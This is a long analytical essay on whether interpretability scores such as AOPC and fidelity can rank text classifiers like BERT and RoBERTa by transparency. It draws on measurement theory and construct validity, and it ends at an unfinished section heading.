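# Whether interpretability metrics can rank AI models by transparency

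## What is being compared when one model is called more transparent than another?

Transparency here means how well a person can understand how an AI model produces its outputs. It is a property of the model, not the developer. A developer can publish its training data, safety policies and accounts and still release a model whose workings nobody can follow. Most current models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic with millions or billions of numerical weights. These weights are set by training rather than chosen individually by engineers, and reading through them explains almost nothing. Researchers have therefore built interpretability metrics, procedures that produce a number meant to measure how well people can understand a model or an explanation of it. Once each model has a score, it is easy to sort the models by score.

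Chen and Ji (2020), in *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, took that step. In one comparison, they trained two copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to classify sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, as positive or negative. They trained one copy in the ordinary way and gave the other, BERT-VMASK, an extra layer that learns to reduce the influence of words of little use for the task. The two copies were right 92.25% and 92.26% of the time, a difference of less than one sentence in the test set. Chen and Ji then used a program called LIME to pick out the five words that mattered most to each prediction, deleted those words, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. The average fall was 35.89 percentage points for ordinary BERT and 46.87 for BERT-VMASK. From this and similar results,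 they concluded that the extra layer makes a model more interpretable.

Each of those two numbers depends on a model, an explanation method, an explanation and a test. The model is the classifier. The explanation method is LIME, a procedure that takes a model and an input and returns an account of why the model gave its output. LIME makes many altered copies of the sentence, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The explanation it returns here is a feature attribution, which scores each word's influence on the output. The deletion test, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), removes words in the order given by the attribution and measures the average change in the model's output. The test therefore evaluates the model only through LIME. If LIME fits ordinary BERT badly, ordinary BERT gets a low score, regardless of what another explanation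 method might have produced.

Chen and Ji also tried another method, SampleShapley. On SST-2 it gave the same order with a smaller gap, 43.16 against 50.44. On a set of Yelp reviews, switching from LIME to SampleShapley raised ordinary BERT's score from 6.30 to 18.06, while the extra layer added 0.19 points under LIME and 0.11 under SampleShapley. The choice of explanation method therefore affected the Yelp scores far more than the choice of model. On a set of short questions called TREC, the order of two versions of an older kind of network flipped with the method, although the margins were too small to be strong evidence. The VMASK version scored higher in 39 of the 42 combinations of network, dataset and explanation method. The extra layer clearly has an effect, but it is harder to say whether it makes the model easier to understand.

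### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. A model trained on human-written justifications can produce very plausible text with no guarantee of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

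Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations would show them which answers are correct, although nothing in the highlighting would reflect how the model decides. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them.

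Chen and Ji present both kinds of evidence as evidence of interpretability. They use AOPC to try to measure faithfulness. They also print example reviews in which LIME picks sentiment words for the VMASK models and words like "plot", "of" and "to" for the ordinary ones, and they take this to illustrate that the ordinary models are less interpretable. The examples may instead show that the ordinary models rely on odd words, in which case an explanation that lists those words is faithful.

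Researchers also disagree about what it shows when two models get different explanations. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is right, different explanations for two models that always agree are evidence against the explanation method. Chen and Ji instead treat differing explanations as a fact about the models. The assumption looks too strong, since two procedures can reach the same answers in different ways, and equal accuracy does not even imply equal answers. But without it, one needs another way to tell a difference between models from a fault in LIME.

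Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be graded. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", since an explanation simplifies the process it describes and will go wrong on some inputs. They propose two ways to grade it. The first is by model and task, so a method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering. The second is by region of the input space, down to single inputs. The first proposal is not enough to rank models by transparency, because it grades the explanation method as used on a given model. Inferring "this model is more transparent" from "LIME is more faithful on this model" requires two more assumptions: that no other method would do better on the rival model, and that a faithful list of influential words amounts to knowing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition of graded faithfulness to future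 research.

### Kinds of transparency

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness would settle only part of the matter, because people mean several things by a transparent model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear formula with a handful of non-zero weights qualifies.
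- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model they can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. For deep networks they have no comparable guarantee.

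Lipton contrasts these three kinds of transparency with post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about an output without necessarily showing how the model produced it. For example, a program might display similar tumours it has processed to explain why it classified one as malignant. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions in roughly this way, even though they have none of the three.

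A model can be more transparent than another in one of these senses and less transparent in another. Linear models have a stronger claim to algorithmic transparency than deep networks. But nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and its parts lose their plain meaning when the inputs are heavily engineered, as they often must be to match a deep network's accuracy. A compact neural network can also be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Lipton therefore argues that the common belief that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks may be true or false depending on the definition, and that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should first specify which definition they are using.

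The comparison between the two BERTs is also mixed. Nobody could simulate either model by hand, and BERT-VMASK is if anything slightly harder to simulate because it has one more layer. But that layer holds a readable importance score for every word in the vocabulary, which is a small gain in decomposability. The AOPC result concerns post-hoc explanation rather than either of these properties.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) divides transparency differently, starting from scientific computing and what a skilled user might know about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models often lack it because years of local patches, made only to keep the model running, can change what the model as a whole computes. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements the algorithm.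 Cosmologists had two standard software packages for the same calculation, and the coding errors were found only when a survey team compared their results. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and reading the code will not reveal this.

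Creel argues that each of the three kinds of transparency can be present without the others. Someone could trace how every unit in a small neural network responds to an image and still not know why the network classified the image correctly. Creel also objects to simulatability if it means following a single input to its output, because the only path a person can follow might be one that immediately ends in an error message.

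In Creel's view, LIME gives a kind of functional transparency about one decision, which may be just what a doctor with a puzzling diagnosis needs, but no structural or run transparency. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between local explanations, which cover a single decision, and global ones, which cover the whole logic of a model. Chen and Ji's AOPC on SST-2 averages over a thousand local explanations. The average describes how well LIME performs on that model in general, but it does not provide a general understanding of the model.

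### Ranking explanation methods and ranking models

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced AOPC in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to compare heatmap methods, not models. They tested three methods for drawing heatmaps over a photograph to show which regions led a network to its classification. They overwrote small squares of the image with random values, beginning with the squares that the heatmap marked as most relevant, and measured how quickly the network's score dropped. They left the networks unchanged throughout, so any quirks in how a network responds to damaged images were the same for all three methods, and a difference in AOPC reflects the heatmaps.

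Ranking models reverses the design by keeping the explanation method fixed and changing the network. This changes both the explanations the method returns and the network's response to an input with pieces missing, so a difference in AOPC between two models can come from either.

Samek and colleagues warned that the quality of a heatmap depends on the classifier as well as the method, and that a random classifier will yield random heatmaps. In a brief final experiment, they compared AOPC across stages in the training of one network and found that it rose and fell with the network's performance. They suggested AOPC as a possible gauge of how good a network is, at least among networks of the same design, so this early use of it across models did not concern transparency. The worry that AOPC reflects performance does not apply to Chen and Ji's pair on SST-2, because the accuracies match. On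 most of their other datasets, however, the VMASK version of BERT was also somewhat more accurate.

Newer theory keeps to the fixed model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight faithfulness metrics in a common form. They require each rewritten metric to rank explanations exactly as the original does, and they allow its scores to differ from the original's by a positive scaling factor and a shift, both of which may vary from model to model. For their purpose this is harmless. For ranking models it would be fatal, as some invented numbers show:

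| | Model A | Model B | Model B, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation method 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Explanation method 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Method 1 beats method 2 in every column, so the doubling doesn't affect the choice between methods. But under method 1, the doubling moves model B from behind model A to ahead of it. Ranking models requires a scale that stays the same from one model to the next, and a metric can rank explanations very well without having such a scale.

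The usual check on a metric would not detect that it puts two models on different scales. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduces diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to whichever of two explanations is known to be more faithful. Diagnosticity is a sensible requirement, but it concerns pairs of explanations, and even a metric with perfect diagnosticity could have this problem.

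The benchmark *ERASER* (2019) is one exception to the fixed-model design. It is meant for comparing models that output a supporting passage, or rationale, with each answer. Its datasets include passages that human annotators marked as support. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, agreement with those annotators is evidence of plausibility, though the benchmark also includes deletion tests intended to measure faithfulness.

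Researchers have mostly compared models using metrics built for another purpose. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compare AOPC across models, including Chen and Ji's, and argue that such comparisons can mislead. Yoo and Qi (2021), whose study is not among the eleven, took low AOPC scores in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* as a sign that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, might be less interpretable than BERT.

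AOPC is one of the input-masking metrics, which hide or delete parts of the input and measure how the output changes. A newer family scores the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, on either how faithful the text is or how much a monitor can detect by reading it. Other metrics measure how well researchers can isolate the parts of the network that carry out a behaviour, or say what those parts represent. These are closest to Lipton's decomposability. The last family measures whether people can predict what a model will do, or how much computation it takes to answer a precise question about the model, so it is closer to simulatability.

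## What must hold for a higher score to mean a more transparent model?

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on an interpretability metric, and a researcher concludes that A is more transparent. The scores do not imply this without further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, analyse a similar problem for benchmarks of predictive performance. They treat any substantial conclusion as resting on the measurements plus a set of assumptions that researchers should state and defend. For a ranking by transparency, the assumptions are roughly these:

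1. The gap between the scores comes from the models, and not from the explanation method, the data or the judge.
2. A given score means the same thing for both models.
3. The score measures the kind of transparency that the conclusion is about.
4. The gap is larger than the error in the scores.

If all four conditions hold, model A is more transparent than model B in the stated sense. If one fails, A may still be more transparent, but the scores are a poor reason to think so.

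Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing: define the conclusion, list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Work on explanation metrics often skips the first steps. Across eleven surveys, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) finds that researchers introduce metrics without stating which property the metrics are meant to measure, and report results without stating the setting in which they are valid.

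### Does the score respond to the model?

In the extreme case, the model hardly affects the score. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) discuss the history of saliency maps, which are heatmaps over an image. The maps' plausible appearance seemed to support them until researchers got similar-looking maps from networks with random weights. A judge who graded such maps by eye could give a trained network and a random one about the same score.

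The explanation method can have a large effect on scores without changing the ranking, provided it affects every model equally. For Chen and Ji's two BERTs on Yelp reviews, changing the method shifted both scores by nearly the same amount. But if LIME suits model A better than model B, a different method may reverse their order, as happened on TREC. The same kind of interaction arises with data and judges. For example, a judge who likes long explanations will favour whichever model writes more.

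### What kind of scale does a ranking need?

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, wrote after a British committee had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone can measure human sensation. He proposed to classify scales by what one can do to the numbers without spoiling them:

| Scale | What one can determine | Permissible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football players |
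| Ordinal | Greater or less | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Equal differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Equal ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length, weight |

Saying that one model is more transparent than another requires only an ordinal scale, but saying that it is 30% more transparent requires a ratio scale. BERT-VMASK's AOPC on SST-2 was about 1.3 times that of ordinary BERT. This ratio is meaningful for falls in confidence, which have a true zero. It would be meaningful for transparency only if equal falls in confidence corresponded to equal amounts of transparency, which nobody has shown.

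Even an ordinal claim may not hold, because most metrics average over many inputs, and an average depends on more than the order of the scores. Suppose model A scores 0.04 on one input and 0.81 on another, and model B scores 0.36 on both. A has the higher average, 0.425 against 0.36. But if the scores only put explanations in order, their square roots are equally valid, because they keep the same order. With square roots, A scores 0.2 and 0.9, B scores 0.6 on both, and B has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.55.

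Stevens says that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he allows them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to fruitful results. Statisticians have argued over his scheme ever since, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software designers using it as a guide. But even someone who rejects Stevens's rules about permissible statistics can still worry that an arbitrary choice of units determines which model ranks first. It is easy to check whether a ranking stays the same under a few reasonable rescalings.

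### Does the score mean the same thing for both models?

Rescaling is harmless to a ranking of two single scores as long as both models get the same rescaling. When each model has its own, the order can change, as it did when doubling one model's scores moved it ahead of the other. Psychologists call the condition that rules this out measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give a definition by the psychometrician Meredith. Let *X* be the observed score, ξ the underlying quantity, *g* the group that a test-taker belongs to, and *F* the distribution of scores. A test is invariant if

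F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every value y and every group g.

In words, once we know how much of the quantity someone has, their group tells us nothing more about their likely score. In the simplest model, the score is

X = α + λξ + ε,

where α is a baseline, λ is how steeply the score rises with the quantity, and ε is random noise. Invariance requires all of these to be the same in every group. There is a weaker condition, metric invariance, under which only λ has to match. That allows researchers to compare changes across groups, but not levels, because the groups may start from different baselines.

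*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives a medical example of how a ranking can go wrong. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, assuming that patients with greater needs cost more. Black patients had less access to care, so their past costs were lower than those of white patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Ranking patients by cost might work fairly well within one group but badly across groups.

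For AI models, each model can be treated as its own group. Imagine a word-deletion test in which model A's confidence can fall a long way, while model B stays fairly confident even with no words left. No explanation, however good, can then get a high score on B. Stipulate that both models have a transparency of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the score is transparency multiplied by the highest score the test allows:

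| | Model A | Model B | Model B if perfectly transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, by stipulation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Highest possible score | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Score | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

A scores twice as high as B although the two are equally transparent. B would still score lower than A even if B were perfectly transparent. In the equation above, α is zero for both models, but λ is 0.90 for A and 0.45 for B. Dividing each score by its ceiling would solve the problem here because the example states the ceilings.

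Nobody could detect this from the scores alone. A score of 0.27 could come from a transparency of 0.60 with a ceiling of 0.45, or from a transparency of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.90. Psychologists can estimate λ separately for each group because they give many questions to many people. A comparison of two models has only one model in each group, and Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not settled whether a language model should count as an individual or a population. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but developers had built many of them from very few pre-trained models.

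Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds between language models even on ordinary benchmarks. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law could raise a model's average without making it more generally intelligent. But AI researchers can alter a test-taker and test it again, which psychologists mostly can't do. For instance, they could multiply a classifier's final outputs by a positive constant before it converts them to probabilities. This changes its confidence but not its decisions, and people should find the altered model about as easy to understand as the original. If the interpretability score changes a lot, it is partly measuring confidence.

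### Does the score measure transparency at all?

Transparency, like anxiety or intelligence, cannot be measured directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed a way to validate a test when there is no accepted standard to check it against. The researcher states how the attribute, or construct, should relate to other things, and then tests those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl call these relations a nomological network.

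They illustrate it with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety and several results, none of which would establish much alone. Scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, and at 0.45 with how tense their fraternity brothers think they are. Patients with anxiety score higher on average than people without a diagnosis. Scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, so the test is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead.

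Jacobs and Wallach distinguish the construct from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. They divide construct validity into seven aspects: whether the scores look plausible, whether the procedure covers what the construct includes, whether the scores agree with other valid measures, whether they avoid tracking something else, whether they predict related facts, whether they support known hypotheses, and what happens when people use them. They stress that validity is a matter of degree.

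Coverage is especially hard to judge for transparency because people disagree about what transparency includes. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers who define aggressiveness differently. One means open assault, and the other also includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence may convince one that a test works and the other that it doesn't. Similarly, showing that a model is simulatable in Lipton's sense does little to show whether it is decomposable. Like Lipton, Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to say which meaning they are using. They do not think everyone must agree on one before measuring anything.

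Metrics can also agree without measuring transparency. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new benchmark, "IntelliBench", whose makers say it measures general intelligence, on the grounds that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. Scores on all these benchmarks might instead reflect how much computation went into training. Two interpretability metrics could likewise agree because both give higher scores to confident models.

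*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people who build benchmarks for large language models deal with such questions. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read them and kept 445. The experts then recorded how each article defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and defended its claims.

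Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests supported comparisons of results in 16.0% of the articles.

These figures have some error. One expert coded most of the articles, and on the 46 that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It covers benchmarks of what models can do, not interpretability metrics, but I would not expect interpretability metrics to do better, since they often lack the known right answers that an arithmetic benchmark has.

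### Can explanations be faithful while the model stays hidden?

Many interpretability scores are meant to measure faithfulness, on the assumption that people who read accurate explanations learn how the model works. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) question this assumption in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. They consider a lender that must tell rejected applicants why it rejected them but does not want competitors to copy its model. The model is a decision set, a collection of rules such as "income below 5K" that rejects any applicant who meets at least one of them.

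If the lender showed each applicant only the rule that they met, a competitor could collect the rules by sending in invented applications. Zhong and colleagues' method, FaithfulDefense, adds conditions that are true of the applicant but unnecessary for the decision, such as "income below 5K and age 20 or under". The method selects conditions that make the explanation cover as few other people as possible. Zhong and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it contains a whole rule that the applicant met.

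They trained decision sets on three credit datasets, each with 480 to 10,459 applicants, and let a simulated attacker send 2,000 queries. They compared six kinds of explanation: the bare rule, the rule with random extra conditions, three versions of FaithfulDefense, and LIME. To test faithfulness, they used the explanations to classify new applicants and measured how often this rejected someone the model would accept. This false positive rate was zero on every dataset for every method except LIME, whose rates were 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%.

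On the two larger datasets, FaithfulDefense usually made the model harder to copy than the bare rule or random conditions did. Sometimes the attacker did about as badly as with no explanations. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is partial, since an attacker with enough queries can still build a good copy.

The false positive rates are zero by definition. Anyone who meets every condition in the explanation also meets the rule inside it, so the model must reject them. The bare rule gets the same score as FaithfulDefense, although it reveals far more about the model. A false positive rate of zero therefore shows that the explanations are correct, but not how much of the model a reader can learn from them.

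The counterexample concerns what a particular audience learns. By "not transparent," Zhong and colleagues mean that outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the model. The lender can read every rule, and a short decision set is about as transparent in Lipton's senses as a model can be. The counterexample therefore does not show that a model can be opaque in itself and still have informative, faithful explanations.

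But the false positive rate has the same weakness for opaque models. If a classifier always gives the same output for the same input, explaining each rejection by listing the applicant's entire file gives a false positive rate of zero, because everyone with an identical file gets the same decision. Yet nobody learns how the classifier works from these explanations. A metric that also rewarded explanations for covering many cases would penalise such narrow ones.

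Reading the LIME rates as transparency scores for the three models would be a different mistake. It would make the 3.33% model seem much more transparent than the 19.78% one, but the same algorithm produced all three as sparse sets of rules, and all three score zero when the bare rules are used as explanations. The rule sets may differ in length, but the LIME rates don't separate that difference from how well LIME works on each dataset.

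### Is the gap larger than the error?

Jacobs and Wallach describe a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who got 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Interpretability scores also vary from run to run. LIME's results depend on a random sample of altered inputs, and they would also shift with a new set of test sentences. If the conclusion is about a way of building models rather than two particular trained models, variation between training runs matters too. If these changes could easily produce the gap between two scores, the gap is not evidence of a difference in transparency, however the study calculates its margin of error.

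More data reduces random error but does not make the other assumptions true. In the example with unequal ceilings, testing a million sentences would only make researchers more certain of the 0.27 gap between two equally transparent models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of fairly stable scores that were not valid. The researchers gave 17 language models psychological tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the wording changed, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

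### Can a rough score still be good enough?

Someone who relies on a single score can reply that scientists don't wait for a perfect instrument, as Cronbach and Meehl's history of the thermometer illustrates. People first judged heat by touch, which is a poor guide, and noticed that a column of mercury tended to expand when things felt hotter. The column proved more consistent than touch. For example, it gave nearly the same melting point for different samples of one material. The kinetic theory of heat explained why it worked only later, but people could already use it to tell boiling water from ice. Perhaps an imperfect transparency metric can likewise rank two very different models.

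I think this reply is right in principle, and the ceiling example shows what "very different" has to mean.

 

A higher score shows that a model is more transparent only if the gap is larger than any that could arise between equally transparent models. If scores start from zero and ceilings never differ by more than a factor of two, a model that scores three times as high as another is more transparent. A model that scores only twice as high may not be, because the difference in ceilings could account for the whole gap.

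Rankings in machine learning are often more stable than the scores behind them. ImageNet is a standard collection of labelled photographs, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on newly collected photographs. On one version of the new test, the thirteen best models each lost between 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points of accuracy, but none moved more than one place in the ranking. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that rankings of algorithms largely carried over from randomly generated medical prediction tasks to clinically meaningful ones, and between two datasets.

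Model rankings can change from one dataset to another. In *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of models that classify images from swallowed capsule cameras, the ranking on one dataset closely matched the ranking on a second but only weakly matched the ranking on a third. Sühr and colleagues say that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, which will rarely be true of language models from two rival companies.

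The analogy is also imperfect because these studies rank models by predictive performance, which researchers can check against known answers. A stable ranking by an interpretability metric would show that the metric consistently measures something, but that could be a model's confidence or size rather than its transparency.

To defend a rough score, researchers would first need pairs of models whose order is undisputed under a specific definition of transparency. For simulatability, they could compare a linear formula that has five non-zero weights with one that has five hundred, or a decision tree with a heavily pruned copy. The simpler model in each pair should score higher. Researchers would also need pairs that ought to tie, such as a classifier and its copy with rescaled confidence, to find out how much the scores of equally transparent models can differ.

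The ranking should then hold up under a different explanation method and different data, by a standard the researchers set beforehand. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for models that sort library records, set such a standard before running three of the four versions of its subject-classification task. Agreement with two collections of real records required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a lower bound above zero, in at least three of the four versions.

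The hardest part is showing that what holds for small models also holds for large ones. Pairs of models with an undisputed order are easiest to find among formulas and trees, and a margin that works for them may not work for two large language models. Physicists faced a similar problem with temperature, since nobody can put a thermometer in the sun. Cronbach and Meehl note that physicists still speak of the sun's temperature and a room's as the same quantity because a well-supported theory connects the two measurements. Researchers have no comparable theory connecting the transparency of a decision tree to that of a language model.

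## Why do word-masking scores differ between models that perform alike?

For a text classifier, a masking test such as AOPC works like this:

1. Run the classifier on a text and record its prediction and its confidence.
2. Use an attribution method to score each word's influence on that prediction.
3. Rank the words by score.
4. Hide the words one after another in that order, by deleting them or putting a placeholder in their place, and run the classifier again each time.
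5. Turn the series of outputs into a number and average it over many texts.

*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) illustrates the test with a phrase from a positive film review. Its attribution method, integrated gradients, moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way. The method ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest.

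| Text | Confidence that the review is positive |
|---|---|
| The beautiful images and solemn words | 99.1% |
| The ___ images and solemn words | 97.6% |
| The ___ ___ and solemn words | 96.4% |
| The ___ ___ and ___ words | 71.7% |
| ___ ___ ___ and ___ words | 86.0% |
| ___ ___ ___ ___ ___ words | 94.8% |

AOPC is the average drop in confidence. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its original prediction for a text of N words, and let xᵢ be the text with the first i words in the ranking hidden. Then

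AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(xᵢ)], summing from i = 1 to N.

The five steps in the table lower confidence by 1.5, 2.7, 27.4, 13.1 and 4.3 percentage points, an average of 9.8. Two common metrics differ only in the order of hiding:

comprehensiveness = AOPC, most important words first
sufficiency = AOPC, least important words first

High comprehensiveness is good because hiding the important words should make the model less confident. Sufficiency should be low, since the model should stay confident while the important words remain. The procedure varies between studies, and *ERASER*, for instance, hides the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words rather than hiding them one by one.

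Fidelity ignores confidence and counts how many words have to go before the prediction flips. If text k has Nₖ words and flips after Cₖ of them, then over K texts

fidelity = 1 − (1/K) Σ (Cₖ / Nₖ).

If a text's prediction never flips, the text counts as if every word had to be masked, so it contributes zero. The film review gets zero because its prediction never turns negative, even though the attribution found the three words whose masking brings confidence to its lowest point.

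### Early comparisons between models

*ERASER* warned that its deletion metrics depend on the underlying model, and reported scores for randomly ranked words as a baseline. Yoo and Qi compared raw AOPC scores without such a baseline. They were studying adversarial training, in which a model also trains on examples altered to fool it. For each dataset, they used LIME to choose up to ten words to delete from each of 1,000 reviews.

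| Reviews | BERT accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | BERT AOPC | RoBERTa AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97 | 95.26 | 7.78 | 0.35 |
| MR | 85.40 | 87.52 | 33.43 | 0.01 |
| Yelp | 96.34 | 97.26 | 12.78 | −1.09 |

They suggest on this basis that RoBERTa might be less interpretable, but the results for one of their own BERT models cast doubt on this. They trained this model on extra examples made by translating reviews into German and back. Its accuracy on MR stayed about the same, at 85.65%, but its AOPC was 0.39. Either a few paraphrases made BERT almost completely opaque, or a score near zero can have another cause, such as LIME failing on that model.

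In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured the share of words they had to hide before a prediction flipped, which is one minus fidelity. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. On IMDB, all four were between 92% and 95% accurate. With the attribution method SHAP, BERT's predictions flipped after 10% of the words were hidden on average, and RoBERTa's after 19%. On financial headlines the order reversed, with 60% for BERT and 54% for RoBERTa.

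Zafar and colleagues also trained each classifier twice from different random starting values. Two BERTs agreed on 94% of film-review sentences, but the words that integrated gradients ranked in the top quarter overlapped by only 53%. This shows that attributions change dramatically with initialisation. Crothers and colleagues cite the work as showing that faithfulness scores change dramatically, but Zafar and colleagues did not report fidelity for the second set of models.

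The result from Zafar and colleagues that most complicates ranking models comes from classifiers whose top layers they had reset to random values. On a task of guessing people's professions from their biographies, this cut BERT's accuracy from 86% to 3%. When they hid words in SHAP's order of importance, the broken classifier changed its answer after 9% of the words and the working one after 15%, so the broken one had the better score. The same happened in ten of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset. The broken BERT also changed its answer sooner when they hid words in random order, after 25% of them instead of 51%. A classifier that barely prefers one answer to another changes its answer easily, which gives it a better fidelity score.

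In *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zhao and Aletras (2024) ran a much larger comparison, between models trained on about a hundred languages and models trained on one. It covered five languages, fifteen tasks and five attribution methods, and they divided each score by the score of a random ranking. In French, comprehensiveness was 1.510 for the monolingual RoBERTa and 1.055 for its multilingual counterpart, XLM-R. In the BERT family, the multilingual model scored higher, 1.259 to 1.057. When Zhao and Aletras hid each word only partly, in proportion to its attribution score, the gaps almost disappeared (1.095 against 1.099 for the RoBERTa pair).

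Zhao and Aletras suggest that larger models are harder to explain. Size can't be the only reason for the differences, since multilingual BERT is also larger than the monolingual BERTs it mostly outscored. They have better evidence that the scores depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. XLM-R breaks up 26.1% of English words, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa. When Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's way of splitting text and kept the rest of the pre-trained network, its comprehensiveness under integrated gradients rose from 1.069 to 1.435, against 1.667 for the French RoBERTa. More than half of the gap seems to have come from how the models split words.

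### Eight classifiers on four datasets

Crothers and colleagues tested the BERT and RoBERTa comparison directly. They took eight public classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa for each of four datasets: film reviews from SST-2, Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, online comments from Civil Comments, and tweets about climate change. They computed fidelity with integrated gradients on 200 texts per classifier, or 1,600 in total. In the table below, F1 measures accuracy in a way that balances false alarms against misses. The last column is calculated from the previous two and gives the average share of words hidden when the prediction flipped.

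| Dataset | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Never flipped | Hidden before a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
| | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
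| | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

Ranking by fidelity would make BERT more interpretable than RoBERTa on three datasets and less interpretable on the fourth. The fidelity gap is largest on Wikipedia, even though the two models perform almost equally well on that task.

### Predictions that never flip

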